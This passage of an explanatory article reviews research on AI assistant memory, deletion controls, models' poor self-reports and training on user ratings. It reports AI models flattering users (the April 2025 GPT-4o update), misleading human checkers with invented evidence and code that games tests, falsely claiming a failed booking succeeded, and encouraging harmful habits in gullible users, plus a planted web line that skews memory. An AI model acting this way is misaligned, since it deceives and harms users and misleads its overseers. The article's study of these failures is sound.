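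They built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and uses a language model to draw inferences from them. Each inference links back to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States explored their own results for about 15 minutes. Each participant then rated about twelve inferences, for a total of 215: six that had stood out to them, and the six that the tool ranked as most sensitive among the rest. In interviews afterward, participants also sketched who should have access to what.

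Most participants were more intrigued than upset. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. They considered 77% of the inferences accurate. That figure can't be generalized to all such inferences, because half had caught the participant's eye and half were chosen because they were sensitive. Participants may also have overrated accuracy, since vague statements about personality tend to sound right to almost anyone.

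Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise had a lot to do with it:

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One participant, whose history suggested that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected that anyone could draw it from what she had typed. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised some version of this concern. These participants rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and most used language models every day, so inexperience doesn't explain the concern.

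Other inferences were wrong, often because the tool treated a task as a self-description. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the tool took a detail from it as a fact about them. It gave another participant somebody else's name. A third had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting. One woman objected, "I only asked you one time," to a habit the tool had inferred from a single request.

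Participants wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, and to set an expiry date on those that mattered only to one task. When an inference was true but private, some were content to leave it in place as long as they could restrict who used it. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act on the user's behalf (2.34) using them. Monteiro and colleagues argue that users need to see the messages behind an inference to make these decisions well, and participants did use the links to those messages to work out where the tool had gone wrong.

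The researchers' tool made the inferences, and ChatGPT may not draw, keep or use the same ones. The study therefore shows how people react when they learn what a model could infer from their chats, but not how well they know what their own assistant has inferred.

### How far 18 interviews go

Both interview studies had 18 participants. If 10% of all users held some belief, the chance of meeting it at least once in 18 randomly chosen people would be

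$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

The four pictures that Zhang and colleagues found probably include most of the common ones among people like their participants, but the researchers could easily have missed a belief held by one user in fifty.

These studies don't give reliable percentages for users in general. Fourteen of 18 participants (78%) felt uncomfortable with at least one inference, but even if they had been a random sample, the true share of users could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. Neither study's sample was random. Zhang and colleagues' participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly students. Monteiro and colleagues recruited through a university, social media and personal contacts, and needed people with enough ChatGPT history to analyse. Pooling the two groups wouldn't help, because they answered different questions in different countries.

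Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, surveyed a larger group, 146 people in the United States, who described 179 occasions on which they had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. Because the survey accepted only people who had had this experience, it can't show how common the experience is. For the same reason, the researchers declined to report how often each kind of information came up. The larger group did provide a wider variety of incidents, which they sorted into 15 categories. These go well beyond health and money to include poor self-image and conflicts with colleagues or friends. New categories stopped appearing after the first 96 people, so they recruited 50 more to check that the list was complete.

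None of these studies measured how many users hold each belief about how memory works. To find out whether users know what their own assistant has stored, researchers would also have to ask them to write down what they think it stored before showing them what it actually stored.

### What deletion removes

Many people surveyed by Xu and colleagues had tried to make an assistant forget something and weren't sure it had worked. Some deleted things repeatedly. Others did nothing, because they didn't know what would help or thought it was too late. One described the information as already "ingested by the model", which again assumes that the model was trained on it.

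Their uncertainty is understandable, because deleting a conversation has different effects in different assistants:

| Assistant | What happens to its memory when the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separate saved memory made from the chat can remain |
| Claude, current memory | Entries made from the chat remain until the user deletes them individually |
| Claude, older memory (still available on Enterprise plans) | The summary drops the chat's contents within 24 hours |
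| Gemini | It stops using information from that chat to personalise replies |

Claude's users have had to unlearn the belief that deleting a conversation makes Claude forget it, which was correct for the older memory. Syracuse University advises people who don't want Claude to remember a one-off task, such as finding caterers for a meeting, to delete the conversation afterwards. With the current memory, a user who follows this advice loses the conversation, but Claude may still remember the task.

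Deleting only the memory entry can also fail to remove a fact. In ChatGPT, the original chat remains, and the assistant may be able to draw on past chats as well as saved memories. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the fact, and to remove the fact from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't delete any chats, and if the user turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the old conversations.

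Gemini is simpler for the user in one way. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a chat also deletes the related activity record and any documents created in the chat. But instructions she asked Gemini to save stay until she removes them separately. Human reviewers also read some chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from her account, even if she deletes the originals.

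A fact can also remain in a conversation after the user deletes the message that contained it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a reader can still infer a user's location from later messages after the first two are removed. The assistant's replies can also reveal the deleted fact. If a user says she lives in Leeds and the assistant recommends a café near Leeds station, deleting her message doesn't remove the mention of Leeds from the reply.

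Users can have trouble finding the right control. Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a mock-up of an assistant with ordinary memory settings and asked them to imagine that they didn't want it to keep what they had just told it. Only three found the settings unaided. Another version let people choose in advance which of 15 categories of information the assistant should never remember, and it kept out of memory any conversation that touched on those categories. Twelve of the 15 participants rated this version's memory as easier to understand. But the rule could be too broad, for example when someone wants the assistant to forget her health problems but remember her allergy.

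One participant tested the ordinary version by asking it to forget a phone number and then asking for the number. The assistant said that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible further up the chat. "I don't believe it", the participant said. The participant was right to doubt the answer, because a model can usually read everything in the current conversation, whether or not anything has been deleted from its memory. Asking again in a later chat would have been a better test, but still not a conclusive one. For example, ChatGPT's memory summary has an option labelled "Don't mention this again", which makes the assistant less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the original source. Someone who chose this option and didn't see the subject mentioned again could easily conclude that the information had been deleted.

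## Whether an assistant can say what it has learned

The easiest way for a user to check what an assistant has learned is to ask it. If she asks, "What do you know about how I like my answers?", it might correctly reply, "You prefer short answers." That reply doesn't show that its next answer will be short, or that it will recognise when she wants a long one.

### Where the answer comes from

An assistant's answer is most dependable when the model can repeat a saved note. But the software doesn't add every note to every message, so the answer "I have nothing saved about that" can be wrong.

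The model can also read the current conversation, including its own replies. If its last three replies were each two sentences long, it can accurately report that it has been keeping them short. That report may not apply to later conversations.

An assistant with an adapter trained overnight may tend to write short replies but have no note about this to repeat. To report the tendency, the assistant would need some access to its own dispositions. Otherwise it can only guess from general information about AI assistants, and the guess may sound as confident as an answer read from a note.

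Asking an assistant what it has learned can also affect the result. "Do you remember that I like short answers?" states the preference, so a yes doesn't show that the assistant had learned it. Any question about length brings up the subject, so if the next reply in the same chat is short, the question may have caused it.

### Remembering without acting

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether systems remembered and acted on the same set of preferences. They used 50 fictional users with 20 preferences each, and prepared three versions of the conversation that revealed each preference. For example, in the direct version of one conversation, a user says that she gets hay fever every spring. In another version, she asks for help with an email that mentions her sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the third, she describes watery eyes on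 windy days and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy, but never mentions an allergy.

Sixteen systems received these conversations, mixed with others about unrelated preferences. Four were language models that read the whole history at once. The other twelve combined a small model, GPT-4o-mini, with different kinds of memory software. Each system was tested twice, in separate sessions so that one test could not reveal the answer to the other. For example, a question in the memory test was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and the action test included a request for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. A system passed the action test if GPT-5 judged that its answer took the allergy into account more than the same model's answer without any memory.

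The main result is the utilization rate:

$$\text{utilization rate} = \frac{\text{preferences recalled and acted on}}{\text{all preferences recalled}}$$

The table gives the results for two of the models that read the whole history.

| How the user revealed the preference | GPT-4o: recalled | GPT-4o: acted on, of those recalled | Gemini 3.1 Flash: recalled | Gemini 3.1 Flash: acted on, of those recalled |
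|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 99.0% | 37.9% | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| In passing, during another task | 37.2% | 28.5% | 56.1% | 47.1% |
| By implication, on a related topic | 60.7% | 30.0% | 80.9% | 52.2% |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best overall but acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it recalled. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it read the whole history and 54.6% when it used Mem0, a program that extracts facts from conversations and stores them separately.

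A correct answer to the memory question gave a user only slightly more reason to expect GPT-4o to act on a preference. Of the 1,000 preferences that came up in passing, GPT-4o recalled 372 and acted on about 106 of those, or 28.5%. It also passed the action test for about 121 of the 628 it couldn't recall, or 19%. Correct recall was a better sign with Gemini, which passed for 47% of the preferences it recalled and about 25% of those it didn't. Some of the passes without recall may be luck, because two answers to the same request can differ for reasons unrelated to memory.

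Feng and colleagues investigated why a system can recall a fact but fail to use it by re-examining the 722 cases in which Mem0 had passed the memory test and failed the action test. Putting the original conversation directly into the model's input fixed 31% of them, so in those cases the software had probably not found the conversation when the user asked about a picnic. A question about a picnic resembles a stored remark about hay fever much less closely than a question about allergies does. In another 53%, the conversation didn't help but a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy" did. In the remaining 16%, even the plain statement didn't help. Users can therefore usually avoid the problem by repeating an important fact in their request, though this defeats much of the purpose of a memory.

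Systems used health preferences at the lowest rate and preferences about therapy and emotions at the second lowest, although they recalled therapy and emotion preferences better than any other kind. Someone who checks that her assistant knows about her allergy and then stops reading ingredients is relying on it to use that knowledge, which systems do less well than recalling it.

The users were fictional and some of the models are old. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and classified 44% as expired, meaning the effect had largely disappeared by September 2026. One expired finding was that models miss facts in the middle of a long text, a weakness that may have contributed to GPT-4o's failures here. The size of the gap in today's assistants is therefore uncertain. But real chat histories are messier than those of the fictional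 users, and Feng and colleagues expect the gap to be wider there.

### When acting on a preference is the mistake

People don't always want an assistant to use what it knows about them, but the action test counts every unused preference as a failure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to memories about the person and one without.

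| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers chose pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the table doesn't describe everyday questions, where the two answers might be nearly identical. People were also inconsistent, and when ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Still, if memories reliably improved answers, the improvement should have been visible in these pairs.

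A preference for short answers can do more harm than an irrelevant personal touch. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines answers that should contain a critical piece of information. With a neutral memory, 4% to 16% of answers left a critical item out. Omissions were more common when the memory contained the user's request for short answers, and 78% to 96% of those omissions came with no sign that anything was missing. Such an assistant has remembered the preference and acted on it, so it would do well on both of Feng and colleagues' tests.

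A note doesn't have to mention length to affect later answers. In the same experiments, when models wrote themselves a note that a user "gets anxious easily" and finds numbers and forms difficult, four of the five left out critical items more often in answers on unrelated topics. In another version, the preference came from a line planted in a web article, and the line also forbade caveats. Gemini's later answers missed a critical item 93% of the time, compared with 21% after the same article without that line. Asking the assistant what it has learned might help here, because the user could recognise that she had never expressed such a preference.

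### Changes that nobody announces

A note that was accurate when the assistant saved it can be out of date by the time the assistant uses it. *STALE* (2026) calls a later remark an implicit conflict when it invalidates a memory without explicitly contradicting it. In its example, a user mentions that she broke her leg playing basketball. If the assistant has a note that she likes to run before work, that note will be wrong for a few months, even though she didn't mention running.

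Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) summarises a study of this problem with nine models and 27,720 test items. The models followed a change in preference almost perfectly when users stated it outright, but when an event implied the change, they got between 2.2% and 13.3% right, compared with 93.3% for people. These figures are less certain than the others in this section because an AI writes Barlark's articles with only occasional human supervision, and the site carries a warning that it may be wrong.

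The models scored below chance, which suggests they were mostly still applying the user's old preference rather than confused about the new one. According to Barlark, this was not caused by the length of the conversations or by too little time to reason. Some models correctly worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't.

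However, accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers framed the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. The failure may therefore be much less severe in daily use than it appears from the headline figures. But with the new framing, assistants also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

No setting of this trade-off suits everyone, because events are ambiguous evidence of a person's interests. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traces 1,554 sustained interests in records of what real people engaged with online. About 13% were fading and 8% were growing, and some came in short bursts that could have been a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. Someone who reads about cruises every evening for two weeks may be planning one holiday. When models failed to notice that an interest had expired, they often built the whole answer around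 it, as in one example about cruise planning.

Asking the assistant what it knows would not reveal this kind of error. It could correctly report that the user prefers short answers and has just started a law degree, but it may have missed that the degree changes her preference, at least for questions about contracts.

### Reporting a trained tendency

Unlike notes and old conversations, tendencies that come from training are not stored as text, so the model has to predict its own behaviour, and researchers can compare the prediction with what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this comparison in *Strangers to Themselves* for twelve model configurations and nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure and giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. To test predictions about giving in, they measured how often each model did so on questions from various school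 and university subjects, then checked whether its predictions were higher for the subjects where it gave in more. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and behaviour rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
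| The same, after seeing a record of its own behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models could predict to some extent how AI assistants behave, but showed little sign of being able to predict how they themselves differed from other assistants. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never give in, and made the same prediction for AI assistants in general. When high rates of a behaviour were harmful, models also gave lower estimates for themselves than for a generic assistant, by 15 percentage points on average. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better at predicting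 how assistants behave but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but did little to improve its predictions of other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing an earlier version of itself. A developer who wanted an assistant to report what a user had taught it would face the same problem, because the assistant keeps changing as the user interacts with it.

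A model's description of itself as concise may not tell a user how long its answers are. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as adding disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of their writing. Across five traits, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the ratings at only 0.09 on average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with 25 models even this could be chance. The models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words (the correlation was 0.12). In this questionnaire, verbosity mostly meant preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers, so a model's claim to be concise may be about padding, while the user is thinking of length.

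What models express has sometimes been a better guide to what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five models in two ways and got consistent results. All five models then gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused requests more often when these involved something they liked less. Their preferences did not consistently predict how well they performed tasks. The match may have been better for donation advice because choosing what to recommend is close to stating a preference. These preferences, like the tendencies that Blandfort and Pawar and Contreras tested, were also the models' own and not learned from a particular user.

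Reading a model's reasoning, when the product shows it, isn't a reliable substitute for asking the model what it learned. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers 15 open models that received hints about a user's preferences. The models sometimes followed a preference without mentioning it in their reasoning. This happened more often when the hint came from a tool, such as a search, than from the user's message, and usually more often when the model had to infer the preference. So the reasoning is less likely to show lessons the user never stated, which are the ones the user would most like to see.

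### Checking "prefers short answers"

Suppose an assistant has saved the note "Prefers short answers" and recites it correctly when asked. On Tuesday the user asks how to descale a kettle and gets eight paragraphs. On Wednesday she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets and gets "Yes, occasionally", though she wanted to know the risks and when to call a doctor. If she had asked the assistant what it had learned before either failure, it would have given the same correct answer.

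For the kettle, she needs to test behaviour without mentioning length. She can ask an ordinary question in a new chat, note the reply's length, then ask the same question with memory turned off. If both replies are long, the note isn't having much effect, and she could try putting "keep it short" in the request itself. If that works, the model can write briefly and the problem is in how the assistant finds or applies the note. If both replies are short, the note may not be the reason, because the model may give everyone short answers to questions about kettles.

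The medicine question needs a different test, because the note is working. A useful design from *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case but not in the other. For example, the user could ask for an explanation of her blood pressure tablets, once for a label on her pill box and once because she is about to start a second medicine. An assistant that has learned when she wants brevity should give a longer answer the second time. *PairPref* also distinguishes replies that openly set a preference aside from those that do so silently. An open reply, such as "This is longer than usual because of the interaction", would help this user by showing her that the note still exists.

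| What has gone wrong | A question that would miss it | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't apply the note | "How do I like my answers?" | An ordinary request in a new chat, with memory on and then off |
| It applies the note too widely | "Do you keep your answers short for me?" | The same request in a casual and a serious situation |
| It leaves out something important | "Was that a complete answer?" | The same serious question with memory off, comparing the contents |
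| The note is out of date | "What have you saved about me?" | A request that depends on the recent change, without restating the preference |
| The preference is in the weights, with no note | "What have you learned from my feedback?" | Several ordinary requests, compared with an assistant that never had her feedback |

She could also ask, "When would you ignore my preference for short answers?" A sensible reply, such as "for medical questions", predicts the model's own behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that such predictions mostly reflect what a good assistant would do. Asking what the ibuprofen answer left out would be more useful, because the model can answer that using information about medicines, without any information about itself. But she would have to suspect that something was missing, and a short, confident "yes" gives her little reason to.

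## Ratings that train a model everyone uses

A saved note changes an assistant for one person, while a thumbs-down can help change it for everyone. The user who gave the thumbs-down then gets the same new model as users who gave a thumbs-up.

### Whose chats and ratings companies use

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The ChatGPT switch that controls this is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Claude's consumer plans let users choose whether Anthropic may train on their chats.

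Opting out of training in ChatGPT doesn't cover conversations that the user rates. Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI doesn't train on content from business accounts by default, but if someone rates a reply in one of Claude's business products, Anthropic may train on that conversation too.

Gemini users can decide in their activity settings whether Google uses their data to improve its AI models. In Google Photos, people at the company don't review Gemini's responses unless the user gives feedback or there is a problem with abuse, according to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*.

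Anthropic removes the user's ID from a rating before using it and doesn't combine the rating with her other conversations. This protects her privacy but removes some context. If she disliked a reply because it ignored something she had said last week, the training data won't reflect that unless she mentioned it again in the rated conversation. If she later deletes the chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, but models already trained on it don't change.

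### From a reaction to a reward

Developers usually use people's reactions to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would receive a reply. The language model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that users can add to its assistant's replies to train a model. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers assembled a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety from models trained on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

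A user who never clicks anything can still supply a rating by complaining. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the follow-ups in the full collection, and the researchers kept about 186,000 replies with a score from 1 to 4:

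| Score | How the user responded |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejected the reply |
| 2 | Corrected an error |
| 3 | Engaged with the reply, for example with a relevant question |
| 4 | Expressed satisfaction |

The reward model learns to estimate the probability that a reply deserves more than each score, and adds these up:

$$R = 1 + P(\text{score} > 1) + P(\text{score} > 2) + P(\text{score} > 3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

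Suppose a user reads a long reply and types "keep it shorter", and the software gives the reply a 2. The reward model trains on the conversation up to that reply and on the number 2, but not on the words "keep it shorter". It has to infer from thousands of other low scores that length was the problem, and it may instead learn to penalize something else the disliked replies had in common.

Edits preserve more of what the user wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from someone who rewrites an assistant's draft email. The developer can train the model to write the edited version, to prefer it to the original, or to write drafts that need fewer changes. The third method uses only the amount of editing, so cutting two friendly paragraphs would count as a large correction and changing the date of a meeting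 as a tiny one, though the wrong date may matter far more to the user.

### How one person's intent disappears

Pooling also makes users outvote one another. Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm reply to a blunt one, and the model currently writes each kind half the time. A reward model of the Bradley-Terry type gives the warm reply a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a lead. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure just described.) In the ideal case, the trained model writes reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

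$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards. In this example, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a warm reply by 1.5.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Share of warm replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

With a strength of 1, the replies match the vote, but with a strength of 10, the 40% of people who prefer bluntness almost never get a blunt reply. The majority didn't ask for this either, since the developer chooses $\beta$ and raters only said which of two replies they liked better, not how often the model should be warm.

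The example assumes that the model can't distinguish the two groups. If people who prefer bluntness also write differently, the model may learn to answer them differently, so pooled training doesn't always produce the same style for everyone.

Some feedback shouldn't be used to train a model that everyone uses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Her correction is useful for her own request, but the model shouldn't learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. They had a language model sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to all users asking the same question. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them. A developer who uses this filter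 would discard about half of the complaints, and the users who made them wouldn't know.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings contributing to an unwanted change is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

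OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift they caused.

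OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

The trial with users had a weakness, because the metrics OpenAI uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If ratings favour agreeable replies, a model that has become too agreeable will tend to do well. The expert testers' unease was more useful because it did not come from user ratings.

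By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it said it would test for sycophancy before each release, treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try new versions early. It also promised to explain the known limitations of its updates. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

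The users whose ratings went into the update had rated individual replies. Someone who clicked thumbs-up on a kind answer about a break-up was judging that answer. She had no way to choose whether the assistant would be equally supportive of a stranger's plan to stop taking his medication. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit all of them.

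### Experiments on training for approval

Two experiments from 2024 had already shown how training for approval can go wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes per program. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and the other on people's judgements of similar answers.

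| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Checkers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that checkers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from visitors' votes | 9.4 | 41% and 48% | 47% and 70% |
| Passages, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 43% and 59% | 41% and 65% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31% and 46% | rose by 18 points |

The models' answers became barely more accurate, if at all. Instead, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the checkers' tests. The result for programs is less surprising given that the researchers based the model's reward on only the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. The checkers also had limited time, though users who rate a reply in passing may spend even less on it.

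Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who rated honestly based on what they could see. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant reported the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

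In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving the other 98% sound advice. Those 98% would have had no reason to suspect this from their own conversations.

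Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The results therefore show what behaviour this kind of training can produce if some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it.

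Meta's test in 2025 involved real users. Each of its three versions answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | none | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. People who clicked the heart presumably meant something like "thank you", but the model learned to end conversations. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. With the higher weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. Han and colleagues recommend keeping the weight low enough to prevent this. The damage was still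 much milder than in the 2024 simulations, perhaps because the helpfulness and safety scores limited what the model could gain from hearts.

In 2026, Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement over accuracy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training on people's preferences should make a model less agreeable on most of these questions.

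They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when people rate replies in their own chats, as ChatGPT's users do. An independent rater may know that the user is mistaken, but the user believes the mistake and will tend to prefer the reply that agrees with it.

### What users notice that other judges miss

Having language models judge the replies instead of users would avoid these problems but lose useful information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to improve replies that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

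Part of this gain is almost guaranteed, because a fix counted if it addressed the complaint, and only one version had read the complaint. In addition, a language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed poorly with a person's on these real conversations. The researchers therefore ran a cleaner test, planting errors in good replies, such as swapping a cause and its effect. The larger model fixed 96% of these errors with feedback and 86% without. The smaller model fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without.

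A strong language model, which was not shown the feedback, compared the two replies in cases where only the model that had seen the feedback fixed the problem. For the real conversations, it preferred the corrected reply only 34% of the time when the larger model had written both, and 54% when the smaller one had. A user who tries a recipe or runs a program can discover a fault that a model reading the reply overlooks.

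This may explain some disappointing earlier results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' complaints helped models with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automatic judges had undervalued the improvements. But Liu and colleagues also found that some users praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, a problem that better judges wouldn't remove.

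Peng and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which users complain about a justified refusal. They found only 572 of these complaints, about 0.3% of their data, and corrected the labels. Without the corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising justified refusals fell from 90% to 29%. The developer's choice to keep or change a few hundred labels therefore had a large effect on what the model learned from everyone's feedback.

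With the corrections, their larger reward model scored 70% on a test of choosing an accurate reply over a wrong one with a more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 63%, though several of them did better on other tests. Meta's reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones. The two projects differed in many ways, but one plausible reason is that complaints often identify a mistake, while users mostly give hearts for a pleasant tone. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model, so pooling feedback can improve what the model learns overall even though it erases what individual users taught it.

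### Whether users know where their ratings go

There is little direct evidence on whether users understand what a shared model learned from their feedback. Researchers who trained models on real users' feedback worked from records of clicks and conversations, and didn't ask the users what they thought would happen to that feedback. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to a model, but they may not have expected a complaint in a chat to be turned into a training score.

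It is easier to establish what companies tell users. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic explained its use of ratings in its privacy policy and in a dialog box that appeared when people gave one. OpenAI's help page warns that opting out doesn't cover rated conversations. A version of the page on OpenAI's main website, dated March 2026, doesn't include that warning, so someone who read only that version could reasonably believe that opting out covered everything. These sources don't show how many people read the notices or remember them when they rate a response.

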